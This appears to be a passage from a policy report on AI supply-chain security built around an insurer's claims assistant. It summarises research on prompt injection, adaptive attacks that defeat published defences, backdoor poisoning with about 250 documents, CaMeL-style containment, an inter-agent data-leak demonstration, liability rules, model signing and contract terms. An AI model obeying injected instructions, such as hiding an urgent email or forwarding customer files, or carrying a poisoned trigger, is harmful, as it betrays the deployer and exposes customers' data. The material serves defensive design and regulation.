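Comparing the first two groups would show whether the baseline helps when organisations receive it with advice. Comparing the last two would show what inspection adds, which is close to what supporters of voluntary codes and supporters of legal requirements disagree about.

After six months, testers who did not know which group an organisation was in would attack copies of all 600 systems in the same ways. For a claims assistant, they might send emails with hidden instructions and record whether any changed a claim. They could also test the gap between suppliers and deployers directly by announcing that a model on a hub was unsafe and timing how long each organisation took to find out whether it used that model.

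The trial would have to rely on tests because real break-ins are too rare. If attackers can change a claim in 20 per cent of systems without the baseline and 10 per cent with it, groups of 200 give about an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. If 2 per cent of organisations suffer a real break-in each year and the baseline halves that, each group would need about 2,300 organisations for the same chance. The organisers could follow the insurance claims of all 600 organisations for several years afterwards to see whether those that did well in the tests also suffered less harm.

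Volunteers for such a trial would probably be more careful than average, so the results might understate the effect of a legal requirement on everyone else. A government that plans to require the baseline from its own suppliers could avoid this problem by choosing at random which contracts the requirement applies to first. It would have to phase in the requirement anyway, and every supplier would eventually have to meet it.

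## Can an AI model be made secure by design?

Google reduced Android's memory errors by writing new code in languages that rule most of them out. AI developers have no comparable way to remove prompt injection, and they may never have one. Data poisoning is also hard to rule out when the training data comes from the web. But secure by design also allows developers to contain weaknesses they cannot remove. The dispute is therefore about how much containment can achieve and what its drawbacks are.

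### Why the cure for SQL injection does not carry over

Parameterised queries stop SQL injection because the database fixes the command, with a gap for the visitor's surname, before it inserts what the visitor typed. That text can't change the command, so the developer doesn't have to recognise an attack, however cleverly it is written.

A language model's instructions are never final, because every token it reads, including those in a customer's email, can influence what it does next. Developers can put markers around the email and train the model to ignore any instructions between them. But the markers are also tokens, and the training produces only a tendency, which an unusual email may overcome. David C describes such methods as attempts to overlay the concepts of instructions and data on a technology that does not distinguish between them.

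David C therefore prefers to think of a language model as an "inherently confusable deputy". In a confused deputy attack, someone with few privileges gets a more privileged program to act for them. Engineers can usually fix this flaw in an ordinary program by making it check whose request it is carrying out. A language model cannot reliably make that check, so David C advises builders to assume that attackers will sometimes fool it. A business that could not tolerate the consequences should perhaps not use a language model for that job.

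This argument concerns current models and doesn't rule out building one with a real boundary between instructions and data. But the history of SQL injection suggests that even a complete fix takes time to spread. Attacks began in the 1990s and peaked around 2010, and according to David C, better defaults made them rare only after a decade of break-ins.

### Defences that failed against determined attackers

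Researchers have published many defences against prompt injection, often with near-perfect test results. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) examined 12 defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks, which are attempts by users to get a model to break its own rules. Most of the original tests had used a fixed set of known attacks. Nasr and colleagues instead adapted their attacks to each defence, using software that proposed an attack, measured how well it worked and improved it. They also ran a competition with more than 500 human participants.

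| Kind of defence | How it is supposed to work | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Marks the untrusted text, or repeats the user's request after it | Above 95% for two defences that had let through as few as 1% of the fixed attacks |
| Training | Teaches the model to ignore injected instructions | 96% for a defence that had let through 2% |
| Filtering | A second model looks for attacks and blocks them | Above 90% for three filters, 71% for a fourth |
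| Hidden checks | Runs a secret test to see whether the text has changed the model's behaviour | 76% for one defence, or 95% when the attacker knew its design |

On a selected group of scenarios, the automated search succeeded 69 per cent of the time, while the human participants between them succeeded every time.

These attackers had advantages that a criminal might lack, including a lot of computing power and, for the filters, a score showing how suspicious each attempt looked. Nasr and colleagues still consider filters useful against unsophisticated attacks. But all 12 defences depend on how a model responds to the attacker's text, which the attacker can keep changing. A buyer should therefore give little weight to a supplier's claim that its product blocked 99 per cent of a standard test set.

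### Newer models and persistent attackers

Models have improved since then, though unevenly. The security company Gray Swan ran a public competition with the British and American government AI institutes and several AI companies. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts to hijack 13 models through text that the models read while doing a task. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) report in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* that no model resisted every attack. The success rate ranged from 0.5 per cent of attempts for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 per cent for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

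In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the model also hid it from the user. In one scenario, similar to the insurer's, a user asked an assistant to check for urgent emails. A fake marketing message got the assistant to mark an email about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary, which looked normal to the user.

Participants could see the conversation and knew exactly which action they had to cause, so Dziemian and colleagues treat their success rates as an upper limit for single-turn attacks, not as an estimate of how often real attacks succeed.

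Later figures come mainly from the companies that make the models. In August 2026, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*, OpenAI reported that its GPT-5.6 Sol model failed against about 0.05 per cent of direct attacks, in which the user types the malicious instruction. It failed against 3.77 per cent of attacks hidden in emails, web pages and other material, the kind the insurer is mostly exposed to.

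These rates cannot be compared with the competition's because attackers have also improved. OpenAI trained an automated attacker, GPT-Red, that found a successful attack on the older GPT-5.1 in 84 per cent of scenarios, compared with 13 per cent for human testers.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, published in September, calls it the company's most robust model so far on a benchmark built from Gray Swan's competitions. Anthropic still adds two protections in some of its products. One inspects material before the model acts on it, and the other can block a dangerous action afterwards.

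A low success rate per attempt may give little protection against an attacker who keeps trying. If each malicious email had a 0.5 per cent chance of working, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success would be 39 per cent after 100 emails and 99 per cent after 1,000. Real attempts are not independent, since an email that fails once will often fail again, but an attacker can also learn from failures. Repeated attempts do not make SQL injection more likely to succeed against a correctly parameterised query.

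The success of attacks on one older model, Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, depended heavily on the setting and the number of attempts. According to Anthropic figures reported by VentureBeat, all 200 attempts failed in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a computer through a graphical interface, the first attempt succeeded 17.8 per cent of the time. By the 200th attempt, attackers had succeeded in 78.6 per cent of cases without safeguards and 57.1 per cent with them.

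### The 250 documents

Data poisoning happens before the insurer chooses a model. Researchers used to assume that an attacker needed to control a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1 per cent. That would have made large models harder to poison, since they train on more text.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), including researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained 72 models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns during training), with proportionally more text for the larger models. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set to teach the model to produce gibberish whenever a certain trigger phrase appeared. They trained each configuration three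 times, then compared each model's output with and without the trigger.

One hundred documents were not enough, but 250 worked at every model size. For the largest model, those 250 documents made up 0.00016 per cent of the training text. If the attack had required 0.1 per cent of the training text, as previously assumed, the attacker would have needed about 155,000 documents of the same length.

The same pattern appeared in fine-tuning. Souly and colleagues trained an existing model to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger. They needed about as many poisoned examples with 100,000 clean examples as with 1,000. Without the trigger, the model still behaved normally, so a buyer's ordinary tests would probably have missed the problem.

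The number 250 is not a general rule. The largest model in the study was small by the standards of 2026, and producing gibberish is much simpler than approving fraudulent claims, for example. The researchers did not test whether a trigger planted this early survives the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In a related experiment, further training on clean text gradually weakened the trigger. A real attacker would also have to get the documents past any filters the developer uses.

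Data poisoning is in one way easier to defend against than prompt injection, because the attacker has to choose the poisoned documents before training, and the developer can then examine both the data and the finished model. With prompt injection, the attacker can study the finished defence before writing, for example, a malicious email. But a developer checking for poisoning doesn't know which trigger phrase to look for.

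The insurer's contractor fine-tunes the model on claims files that customers partly wrote. If some of those files are poisoned, adding more clean ones might not dilute their effect. The contractor can search the files for odd repeated phrases and record which ones it used, so that it can retrain the model if someone later finds a problem. Neither the contractor nor the insurer can do this for the web text used to train the original model, so they need protections that still work if the model has a hidden trigger.

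### Limiting what a fooled model can do

Least privilege offers some protection, because a hijacked model can use only the access it has. David C recommends a simple version in which a model's privileges drop to a person's level when it processes text from that person. The idea came out of an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista.

A stranger may write to the claims department but may not read other people's files or close a claim. Under this rule, an assistant with a stranger's email in its input could only draft a reply or flag the message for an employee. Since email addresses are easy to forge, the insurer would have to treat nearly every sender as a stranger.

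The rule gives strong protection, but the assistant can no longer update claims, which is part of what the insurer bought it to do. An employee could instead approve each update. The approval screen should then show the exact change to the database, since a hijacked assistant might describe a harmful change as harmless.

The insurer could also run the assistant in a sandbox that lets it reach only certain services. But *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that if the sandbox allows email, an injected instruction can still make the assistant send out confidential data in a plausible message. The sandbox limits which services the assistant can use, but not whose data it sends through them.

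### CaMeL and the insurer's assistant

CaMeL (Capabilities for Machine Learning) is designed to control both. Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich published it in 2025. It builds on Willison's idea of having one model decide what to do and a different model read the untrusted text.

Suppose a claims employee types: "Read the latest email on claim 4471, record the repair invoice and tell the customer we have it." A CaMeL version of the assistant might write this plan:

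```python
email   = read_latest_email(claim="4471")
total   = ask_reader("What is the invoice total?", email, Amount)
address = look_up_customer(claim="4471").email
record_invoice(claim="4471", amount=total)
send_email(to=address, text="We have received your invoice.")
```

The steps below follow the account that Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026) give in *CaMeLoT*, applied to this example:

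1. The planning model reads the employee's request and a description of the available tools, and writes the plan. It never sees the email.
2. An interpreter, which is an ordinary program and not a language model, carries out the plan. It fetches the email and attaches tags recording where the text came from and who may read it.
3. A second model, the reader, extracts the invoice total from the email. It has no tools, so it cannot send or change anything itself.
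4. The interpreter stores the total with a tag showing that it came from an outsider's email.
5. Before each action, the interpreter checks the insurer's policies. These are short pieces of code that look at the action, the values it would use and their tags, then allow or refuse it.

Suppose the email contains a hidden instruction to approve the claim and forward the customer's file to another address. Even if the instruction fools the model that reads the email, the plan has no step that approves a claim or forwards a file, and the email cannot add one. CaMeL resembles a parameterised query in that its plan is complete before the untrusted text arrives.

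The attacker can still influence the values in the plan. The reader might report an invoice of £9,000 instead of £900, and the plan would record it. The insurer needs a policy for this, such as holding any total above £500 that came from an email until an employee has checked it. Another policy could restrict replies to addresses taken from the customer database. If the steps in a plan depend on whether an invoice is attached, the email can also affect which steps run.

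CaMeL suits tasks that can be planned before the email is read. "Deal with today's emails" is much harder, because the customers' requests are in the emails and the assistant is supposed to carry out some of them. The insurer could list the requests it will accept and write a plan for each. The assistant would then be safer but work more like an online form.

A poisoned model is less dangerous in this arrangement too. A trigger phrase in an email would reach only the reading model, which has no tools. If an employee's request happened to contain a hidden trigger for the planning model, that model could write a harmful plan, but the policies would still apply to each action.

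CaMeL's policies check one action at a time, as the plan runs. Nikolaou and colleagues added a check of the whole plan before it starts. The insurer could use it to require an adjuster's approval before any claim closes. If a plan lacks that step, their system sends the planning model an explanation of the problem and requests a new plan. The check is conservative, so it may reject some safe plans.

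### The cost in usefulness

*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all attacks on a standard set of test tasks while performing about as well as an unprotected system. More recent tests found a larger drop in performance. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) tested five models in systems where one agent assigns work to several others. When each agent used CaMeL, the share of professional tasks completed fell by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Some loss is understandable, since the planning model must specify how a tool's output will be used before the tool has returned it.

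Peters-Gill and colleagues measured security on a different set of tasks, with 949 attacks on each model:

| Model | Attacks that succeeded without CaMeL | With CaMeL on each agent |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% |

CaMeL was plainly worthwhile for the two most vulnerable models. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack without it, but that doesn't show that an insurer using that model would get no benefit from CaMeL in return for a less useful assistant. The attacks came from an existing test set, and Nasr and colleagues showed how quickly good results on such sets can collapse. Peters-Gill and colleagues also warn against treating zero successful attacks as immunity. The stronger argument for CaMeL is that outsiders can't change its plan, even with a new attack.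 It is still unclear how much this adds for the strongest models against attackers who adapt.

The few attacks that got past CaMeL all exploited the same gap, which matters for supply chains. When one agent includes untrusted text in a request to another, the second agent can treat that text as trusted. In a demonstration, Peters-Gill and colleagues asked a group of agents to summarise job applicants' details from a database and send the summary to a colleague. Someone had planted an instruction in the database to email the details to an outside address. The agent that read the database and the agent in charge both treated this text as untrusted. But the agent in charge then put the summary into its request to the agent that sent messages, which treated the whole request as a trusted instruction and emailed the data to the outside address.

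Each agent had worked as designed. If three suppliers had built them, each could have shown that its own product was secure, and the applicants' data would still have leaked. The researchers fixed this by making agents pass untrusted material separately from instructions, with its tags attached. No attacks succeeded after that, but the share of tasks completed fell by a further 3.2 points on average. The fix works only if all the agents follow the same rules for exchanging data, so the suppliers would have to agree on those rules.

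A partial version of such a design may achieve very little. *INFUSE* (2026) tested a CaMeL-style control and a least-privilege control called Progent on five models. Neither clearly reduced successful attacks, and Progent cut usefulness by 64 to 75 per cent on three of the four models where this was measured. The paper adapted both controls for command-line agents and limits its conclusion to those adaptations. One possible explanation for the results is that a single command-line tool can do almost anything, so restricting an agent to that tool prevents very little. The insurer would therefore learn less from a supplier's statement that its product "uses CaMeL" than from a list of the actions an email can affect.

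### What a baseline can fairly require

The requirement in EN 304 223 to "withstand" attacks is too strict for language model developers, but a baseline with no requirement to resist them would be too lenient. In Gray Swan's competition, attacks succeeded 17 times as often against the most vulnerable model as against the most resistant one, so developers can do a good deal to make attacks harder.

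A fair baseline could require developers to test each model against attackers who know its defences and can keep trying. Developers should publish the results separately for each kind of use, with the number of attempts allowed. An average would have hidden the difference between Claude Opus 4.6's results in a restricted coding environment and its results when operating a graphical interface. Developers should also screen their training data and record its sources, although they cannot guarantee that screening will catch every poisoned document.

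A supplier that builds the model into a working system, like the insurer's contractor, can do more. It can prevent outsiders' text from determining which actions the system takes, and tell the customer in writing what that text can still influence. For the plan above, the contractor would tell the customer that the text can still influence the invoice total. If the system passes work to another supplier's agent, someone must test the system and the agent together, because separate tests would not reveal the gap that Peters-Gill and colleagues found.

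The deployer has to decide how much damage it could accept. David C suggests assuming that an attacker who hijacks the model has direct access to all its tools. The insurer can ask, for each of the assistant's tools, what would happen if a stranger controlled it. If the insurer could not accept the result, it should remove the tool or require an employee's approval to use it. It should also log what the model reads and any actions that the policies block, since repeated blocks may mean that someone is still refining an attack.

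By this test, the insurer could reasonably let the assistant draft replies and record small invoices, but should not let it close a claim based on the contents of an email.

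## Who should bear each duty, and can a buyer check it was met?

Limiting the damage from prompt injection takes work by several companies. Legal scholars' general rule for dividing such work is that the duty to prevent a harm should fall on whoever can prevent it most cheaply. But assigning a duty to a supplier does little for a buyer who cannot check whether the supplier has met it.

### The cheapest cost avoider

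The rule comes from Guido Calabresi, an American legal scholar. As Schäfer and Schönenberger (1998) summarise his 1970 book, accident law should do justice and, beyond that, keep total costs as low as possible, including the harm from accidents, the cost of preventing them, and the cost of insuring against them and administering the law. Calabresi and Melamed (1972) concluded in *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability* that this goal suggests putting the cost of accidents on the party that "can most cheaply avoid them". That party then has a reason to pay for prevention whenever it costs less than the harm.

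Rosenzweig (2013), in *Cybersecurity and the Least Cost Avoider*, explains the idea with a railway whose engines throw sparks onto hayfields. Moving the hay would cost each farmer $1,000, and fitting spark arrestors to the engines would cost the railway $100,000. A lone farmer should therefore move the hay, but if there are more than 100 farmers, the railway should fit the arrestors. Rosenzweig thought software makers were probably in the railway's position, but he called this an empirical question and was open to contrary evidence.

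### One check or a thousand

Suppose 1,000 companies use the same language model. An attacker might exploit a weakness in the model that testing would have revealed, or the excessive database access that one company gave its assistant. The figures below are invented and assume that each precaution prevents the whole loss.

| Precaution | Cost if the developer does it | Cost if the deployers do it | Expected losses if nobody does it |
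|---|---|---|---|
| Test the model for the weakness | £50,000, once | £2,000 each, £2 million in total | £3,000 each, £3 million in total |
| Limit access to the database | £5,000 per deployer, £5 million in total | £500 each, £500,000 in total | £2,000 each, £2 million in total |

Giving the duty to test to the developer saves £1.95 million. Testing costs the developer 25 times as much as it costs any single deployer, but the developer tests once, while the deployers would repeat the same work 1,000 times.

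Deployers can limit an AI system's access more cheaply than developers can. An insurer's staff know which records a claims assistant needs, while the developer would have to study each customer's business. If the law made the developer pay for losses caused by excessive access, the developer would still not limit it, because £2 million in compensation is cheaper than £5 million in prevention.

Assigning both duties to the developer would cost £5.05 million, assigning both to the deployers would cost £2.5 million, and dividing them would cost £550,000. The rule therefore supports Lord and Zabierek on flaws that every customer shares, but not on risks that depend on how one customer uses the product. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) describes the same split in knowledge, in which users understand best how they will use a system but may not know about limitations found further up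 the supply chain.

Some lawmakers and security experts have also argued for dividing responsibility. In *On Software Liabilities*, Schneier (2024) repeats a point he first made in 2003, that the software vendor should not bear all the liability for an attack, nor the network owner all the cost. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim* (2026) describes a law Colorado passed in 2026 that divides liability between developers and deployers according to how much each is at fault. The law covers discrimination claims over important decisions that automated systems influenced, so it would not apply to a break-in.

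### Why the cheapest party may still do nothing

The 1,000 deployers would struggle to arrange testing with the developer themselves, because they do not know each other, they cannot judge how good the test is, and each would benefit from it without paying. This is why legal responsibility matters. The economist Ronald Coase pointed out that if bargaining cost nothing, it would make no difference whom the law held responsible. Each deployer would then pay the developer £50 to test the model, because each expects to lose £3,000 otherwise.

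*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a similar problem mathematically, with one AI provider and several competing companies that build on its product. The provider may spend too little on safety because its fees do not capture the full benefit to everyone else. A compulsory minimum raises spending in the model, though a strict one lowers profits and could drive the provider out of the market. Making the provider liable for accidents changes less than one might expect, since it may pass the cost on in its fees. The accidents considered are things like bad legal advice from a chatbot, and the model does not include an attacker who adapts to defences, so the result applies only loosely to security.

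More than one company can often reduce the same risk. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) warns that a company that bears none of the loss will do too little to reduce the risk, even if another company is fully liable. This is a good reason to hold both the contractor and the insurer responsible for an assistant's access rights, as EN 304 223 does, but they need different tasks. The contractor can list the access that each feature needs, and the insurer can approve or refuse each item.

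Calabresi's rule has two weaknesses as a guide to legislation. Nobody has real figures for the table, so legislators have to estimate who can prevent a harm at the lowest cost. And that company or person may be unable to afford the work, like PHP's maintainers. Calabresi and Melamed accept that a society may also care about who ends up richer or poorer, so lawmakers can still make someone else pay.

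### The contractor, the cloud host and the hub

Once the insurer's contractor has fine-tuned the model, the model maker's test results no longer cover the version the insurer uses. The contractor should therefore test the new version, and it can do so more cheaply than the insurer because it has the tools and knows what it changed. Similarly, the EU's AI Act treats a company that substantially modifies a high-risk system as its provider.

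Sometimes nobody can tell whether a weakness came from the original model or from the fine-tuning. Calabresi and Melamed suggest that when it is unclear who could avoid a harm at the lowest cost, the cost of the harm should fall on whoever can most easily get that party to act. Here that is the contractor, which chose the model and can switch to another, whereas the insurer may not know who made the original model.

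The cloud provider can isolate customers from one another, protect the machines and keep logs at a low cost per customer. It doesn't know whether the insurer's claims assistant should be able to change payments, and its contract may forbid it to look. Rosenzweig described a similar problem for internet providers, which could block malicious traffic but lacked clear legal authority to inspect it. He thought it would be very unjust to make them liable without giving them that authority. The cloud provider's duty should therefore cover only what it controls. The UK government's code recommends that a deployer get assurance from any outside company that handles AI security risks in its infrastructure, and the insurer could ask the cloud provider for evidence of isolation and logging.

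A public hub can scan a file once for everyone who downloads it. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (2025) reports that Hugging Face already scans for malware, exposed passwords and keys, and pickle files, which can contain code. But if a thorough security test cost £2,000 (an invented figure), testing two million models would cost £4 billion, mostly for models that hardly anyone uses. Testing only the 1,000 most popular would cost £2 million, which a large hub, its commercial users or a government might reasonably fund.

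The hub's clearest duty is to warn people who downloaded a dangerous model, because only the hub has a record of which accounts downloaded it. The warning would not reach people who downloaded the model anonymously or got a copy elsewhere.

### Open-weight models and the House report

The maker of an open-weight model can usually test it at the lowest cost, but may have no duty to its users. On 20 November 2026 the Republican chairs of the US House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party published an investigation into American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. The committees had requested documents from Airbnb, the delivery company DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026).

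Airbnb told the committees that it runs adapted versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on US servers, where Chinese models help with about 80,000 of its exchanges with guests and hosts each day. DoorDash had deployed 25 families of Chinese models and estimated that replacing one embedded in a larger system would take six months. According to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026), both companies said they had no commercial agreement with any Chinese developer and had paid none. Without such an agreement, neither company has a contractual right to a repair, a warning or compensation from the developers.

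Suing the maker would also be difficult. Choi's *Tainted Source Code* (2025) explains that open-source software has long escaped negligence liability in the United States, partly because of its licence terms and partly because contributors are often unpaid, scattered and anonymous. A company that releases a model is easier to identify, but if it is in China, an American court may struggle to enforce a judgment against it.

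The testing then has to happen further down the supply chain. The cheapest option is for one organisation to test the model publicly, which would cost far less than hundreds of private tests. The committees note that NIST has already identified a model from the Chinese company Zhipu as the open-weight model most capable of cyberattacks. A test of how easily attackers can hijack a model would be more useful to companies like DoorDash than this finding about what attackers could do with one.

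Smalley (2026), in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House*, reports that the committees made 12 recommendations, including systematic evaluation of Chinese models, an AI bill of materials, a standard for where models come from, and a ban on Chinese models in federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. The committees' aims go beyond security testing and include American competitiveness. The ban would not solve the problem of missing contracts, because an American open-weight model downloaded for free may also come without any promise from its maker. Evaluation and better records would help with models from any country.

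Until such tests exist, the duty falls on whoever first puts the model into a commercial product. DoorDash has engineers who can evaluate a model, but the insurer doesn't, so the insurer's contractor should have to test the model or choose one that someone competent has tested.

### What a signature proves

If the contractor says it used a particular model, the insurer may want proof. EN 304 223 requires developers to publish hashes, the digital fingerprints of files, so the contractor can compare its copy with the published value. But an attacker who takes over the model's page can replace both the file and the hash, and the two will still match.

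A digital signature closes this gap. The developer signs with a secret key, and anyone can check the signature with a matching public key. An attacker who controls the page but does not have the secret key cannot sign in the developer's name. CoSAI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), by an industry coalition for AI security, describes how this works for a model:

1. The developer computes a hash for each of the model's files, including the weights, the settings and the tokenizer.
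2. It lists the hashes in a single document, the manifest, and signs that.
3. The contractor checks that the signature is valid and belongs to someone it has decided to trust.
4. The contractor computes the hashes of the files it received and compares them with the manifest. If any differ, it rejects the model.

Signing one manifest prevents an attacker from combining genuine weights with a tampered tokenizer. CoSAI recommends checking the signature when the files arrive and again just before loading them, in case someone has altered them in storage. It also wants hubs to check signatures so that they can reject a model containing files the manifest does not list.

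A valid signature shows that the files are the ones the signer signed. Google (2025), which helped release the first stable version of a common signing tool, describes the benefit as knowing that an application uses exactly the model its developers created. That model may still be dangerous. For example, if a company unknowingly trains a model on 250 poisoned documents and signs it, every customer's signature check will succeed.

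CoSAI accepts that signing does not guarantee a model's performance or robustness, but also writes that signing makes producers "immune to claims of negligence". That can't be right, because if a company trained its model carelessly, its signature helps to establish that it was the company responsible.

Attackers have also obtained valid signatures for malicious software. LiteLLM's release system signed the malicious version of October 2026. On 1 June that year, attackers hijacked an automated build system at the software company Red Hat and used it to publish 32 malicious packages on npm, the main public index for JavaScript. The packages carried valid signed records of how they were built, according to Tech Times' *Red Hat npm Packages Compromised, 57 More Follow* (2026). Mascellino (2026), in *Attackers Abuse npm Trusted Publishing in GHAPPIER Campaign*, reports another such case from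 September.

The link between a name and its owner can also fail. In October, *npm Trusted Publishing flaw exposed 1,500+ npm packages to takeover* (Zorz, 2026) described a flaw that let anyone who claimed an abandoned project name on the code-sharing site GitHub publish new versions of packages that still trusted that name. GitHub said it had fixed the flaw.

Fine-tuning a model changes its weights, so the original signature no longer matches and the contractor has to sign the new version itself. The same happens when somebody quantizes a model, which means storing its numbers less precisely so it runs on cheaper machines. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (2026) calls this a "verifiability gap". The insurer needs a chain of signatures in which the contractor states which signed model it started from and how it changed that model. The insurer still has only the contractor's word that this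 description is true.

Large suppliers have started to sign their models. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* says the company has signed all its own models in its NGC catalogue since March 2025, and OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) reports that Google's hub, Kaggle, supports the same method. Fewer users seem to check the signatures. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026), a study of how servers load models, found that verifying a signature during the download was still a manual step. A cloud provider could automate this check for all its customers, and it should be on by default.

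Nobody seems to have counted how many models on public hubs are signed. For ordinary code, *Claimed or Attested* (2026) examined 5.87 billion recorded changes and found that programmers had signed 17.59 per cent of them, even though tools for signing code have existed much longer than tools for signing models.

### Bills of materials and renamed models

An AI bill of materials for the claims assistant would list the original model and its version, the claims files the contractor used for fine-tuning, and every software package. CycloneDX, a common format for such lists, can describe models and datasets as well as code, and is now a standard, ECMA-424. If a hub withdraws a model, the insurer can search its lists to find out within minutes whether it is affected.

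The list does not show that the components are safe or that the supplier listed them all. Its accuracy also depends on what its writer was told. The House committees warn that companies can download a model, adapt it, rename it and pass it on in other products without disclosing its origin. The insurer's contractor could copy the new name into its list in good faith.

Researchers are developing ways to detect a model's ancestry. Some developers hide a mark in a model's weights or in the text it produces, and some tests compare two models to see whether one descends from the other. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) says these methods can be evaded but are still informative in many cases. Training data is harder to trace. According to *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025), nobody has an efficient way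 to tie signed records of training data to the resulting models. A supplier could list a clean dataset but train on another, and the buyer would have no technical way to tell.

### Practices, statements and tests

Buyers can also ask how a supplier develops its products. SP 800-218A (2024) is the AI companion to NIST's general guide to secure development, which was the basis for the withdrawn American attestation rule. It is for companies that produce models, companies that build systems with them, and buyers. It recommends that developers analyse training data for signs of poisoning, record where the data came from if they know, and protect model weights from unauthorised changes.

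SP 800-218A gives the insurer a sensible list of questions, but a supplier cannot pass or fail it because it sets no thresholds, such as the number of attacks a model must survive. The buyer should therefore ask for evidence of each practice. In July 2026, the Center for Internet Security and the industry group SAFECode published a guide that links the practices in NIST's general guide to documents a developer would produce when following them (CIS, 2026). A contractor that says it tests each release should be able to show the report on the latest one.

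An attestation is weaker evidence than such documents, though some suppliers will be more careful about what they sign than about what they claim in marketing material.

Buyers most need to know whether an attacker could make the product do harm, and independent testing comes closest to showing this. The UK code recommends outside testers with skills relevant to AI. The insurer should check that the test report gives the hash of the version it is buying, since results from last year's model may be weak evidence about this year's. It should also check how many attempts the testers made. If they make 300 independent attempts and none succeeds, the true success rate could still be 1 per cent, because an attack with that rate fails 300 times in a row about 5 per cent of the time. At that rate, a criminal who sends 1,000 emails would probably succeed at least once. Any number of tests could also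 miss a hidden trigger if none of them included it.

An audit examines records and staff instead of attacking the product. An auditor can find out whether the contractor cancels leaked keys, who can change the assistant's instructions, and whether anyone reads the alerts. Tests of the model would miss all of this, and a good audit might have caught LiteLLM's uncancelled key. But an audit covers a past period and a limited scope, and the supplier usually pays for it, so the insurer should ask for the full report and not just the certificate.

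Calabresi's reasoning also applies to checking, since what buyers and suppliers spend on it is part of the total cost he wanted to minimise. If a contractor has 100 customers, one audit that all of them can read costs much less than 100 questionnaires, and the auditor can look more closely than any one customer could.

### What to put in the contract

No law or standard covers some duties, and others are only recommended. The insurer can make many of them binding when it hires the contractor.

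| Gap | Contract term |
|---|---|
| The insurer does not know what is in the assistant | The contractor supplies a bill of materials with hashes and updates it with every release |
| Test results describe the original model | The contractor tests the fine-tuned version against adaptive attacks and hands over the full results |
| A new version behaves differently | The contractor gives 30 days' notice of model changes, except urgent repairs, and keeps the previous version available |
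| Access grows after launch | Nobody widens the assistant's access without written approval from a named manager at the insurer |
| Nobody passes on warnings | The contractor watches for notices about every listed component and reports serious ones within 24 hours, for as long as the assistant is in use |
| Nobody can reconstruct an attack | The system records which emails were in the model's input before each action, and the insurer can read the record |
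| The contractor's promises are hard to check | The insurer can see independent audit reports and commission its own test after a serious incident |

The term on new versions matters even without an attack. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) points out that an update to a base model can introduce errors into products built on it without the deployer knowing or being able to reverse the change.

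The contractor should also have to put the same terms in its contracts with suppliers. According to *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026), a company can usually see little of the chain beyond the companies it deals with directly, a limit researchers call the "accountability horizon". Each contract that passes the terms down lets the insurer see one company further, until the chain reaches a supplier that has no contract with anyone, such as the maker of a free model. The contractor can agree to answer to the insurer for that model as if it had made the model itself. It will charge more for this, but it will also have a reason to choose the model carefully.

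A company's promise to pay for losses is worth only what the company can pay. If a contractor accepts liability of £2 million but has only £50,000 in assets, the insurer bears nearly all the risk unless the contractor has its own insurance that covers AI incidents.

A large AI company may refuse all these terms. The insurer can still base the assistant's access on the evidence it has received. An assistant with no test results could draft replies for employees to check, but it should have no access to payments.
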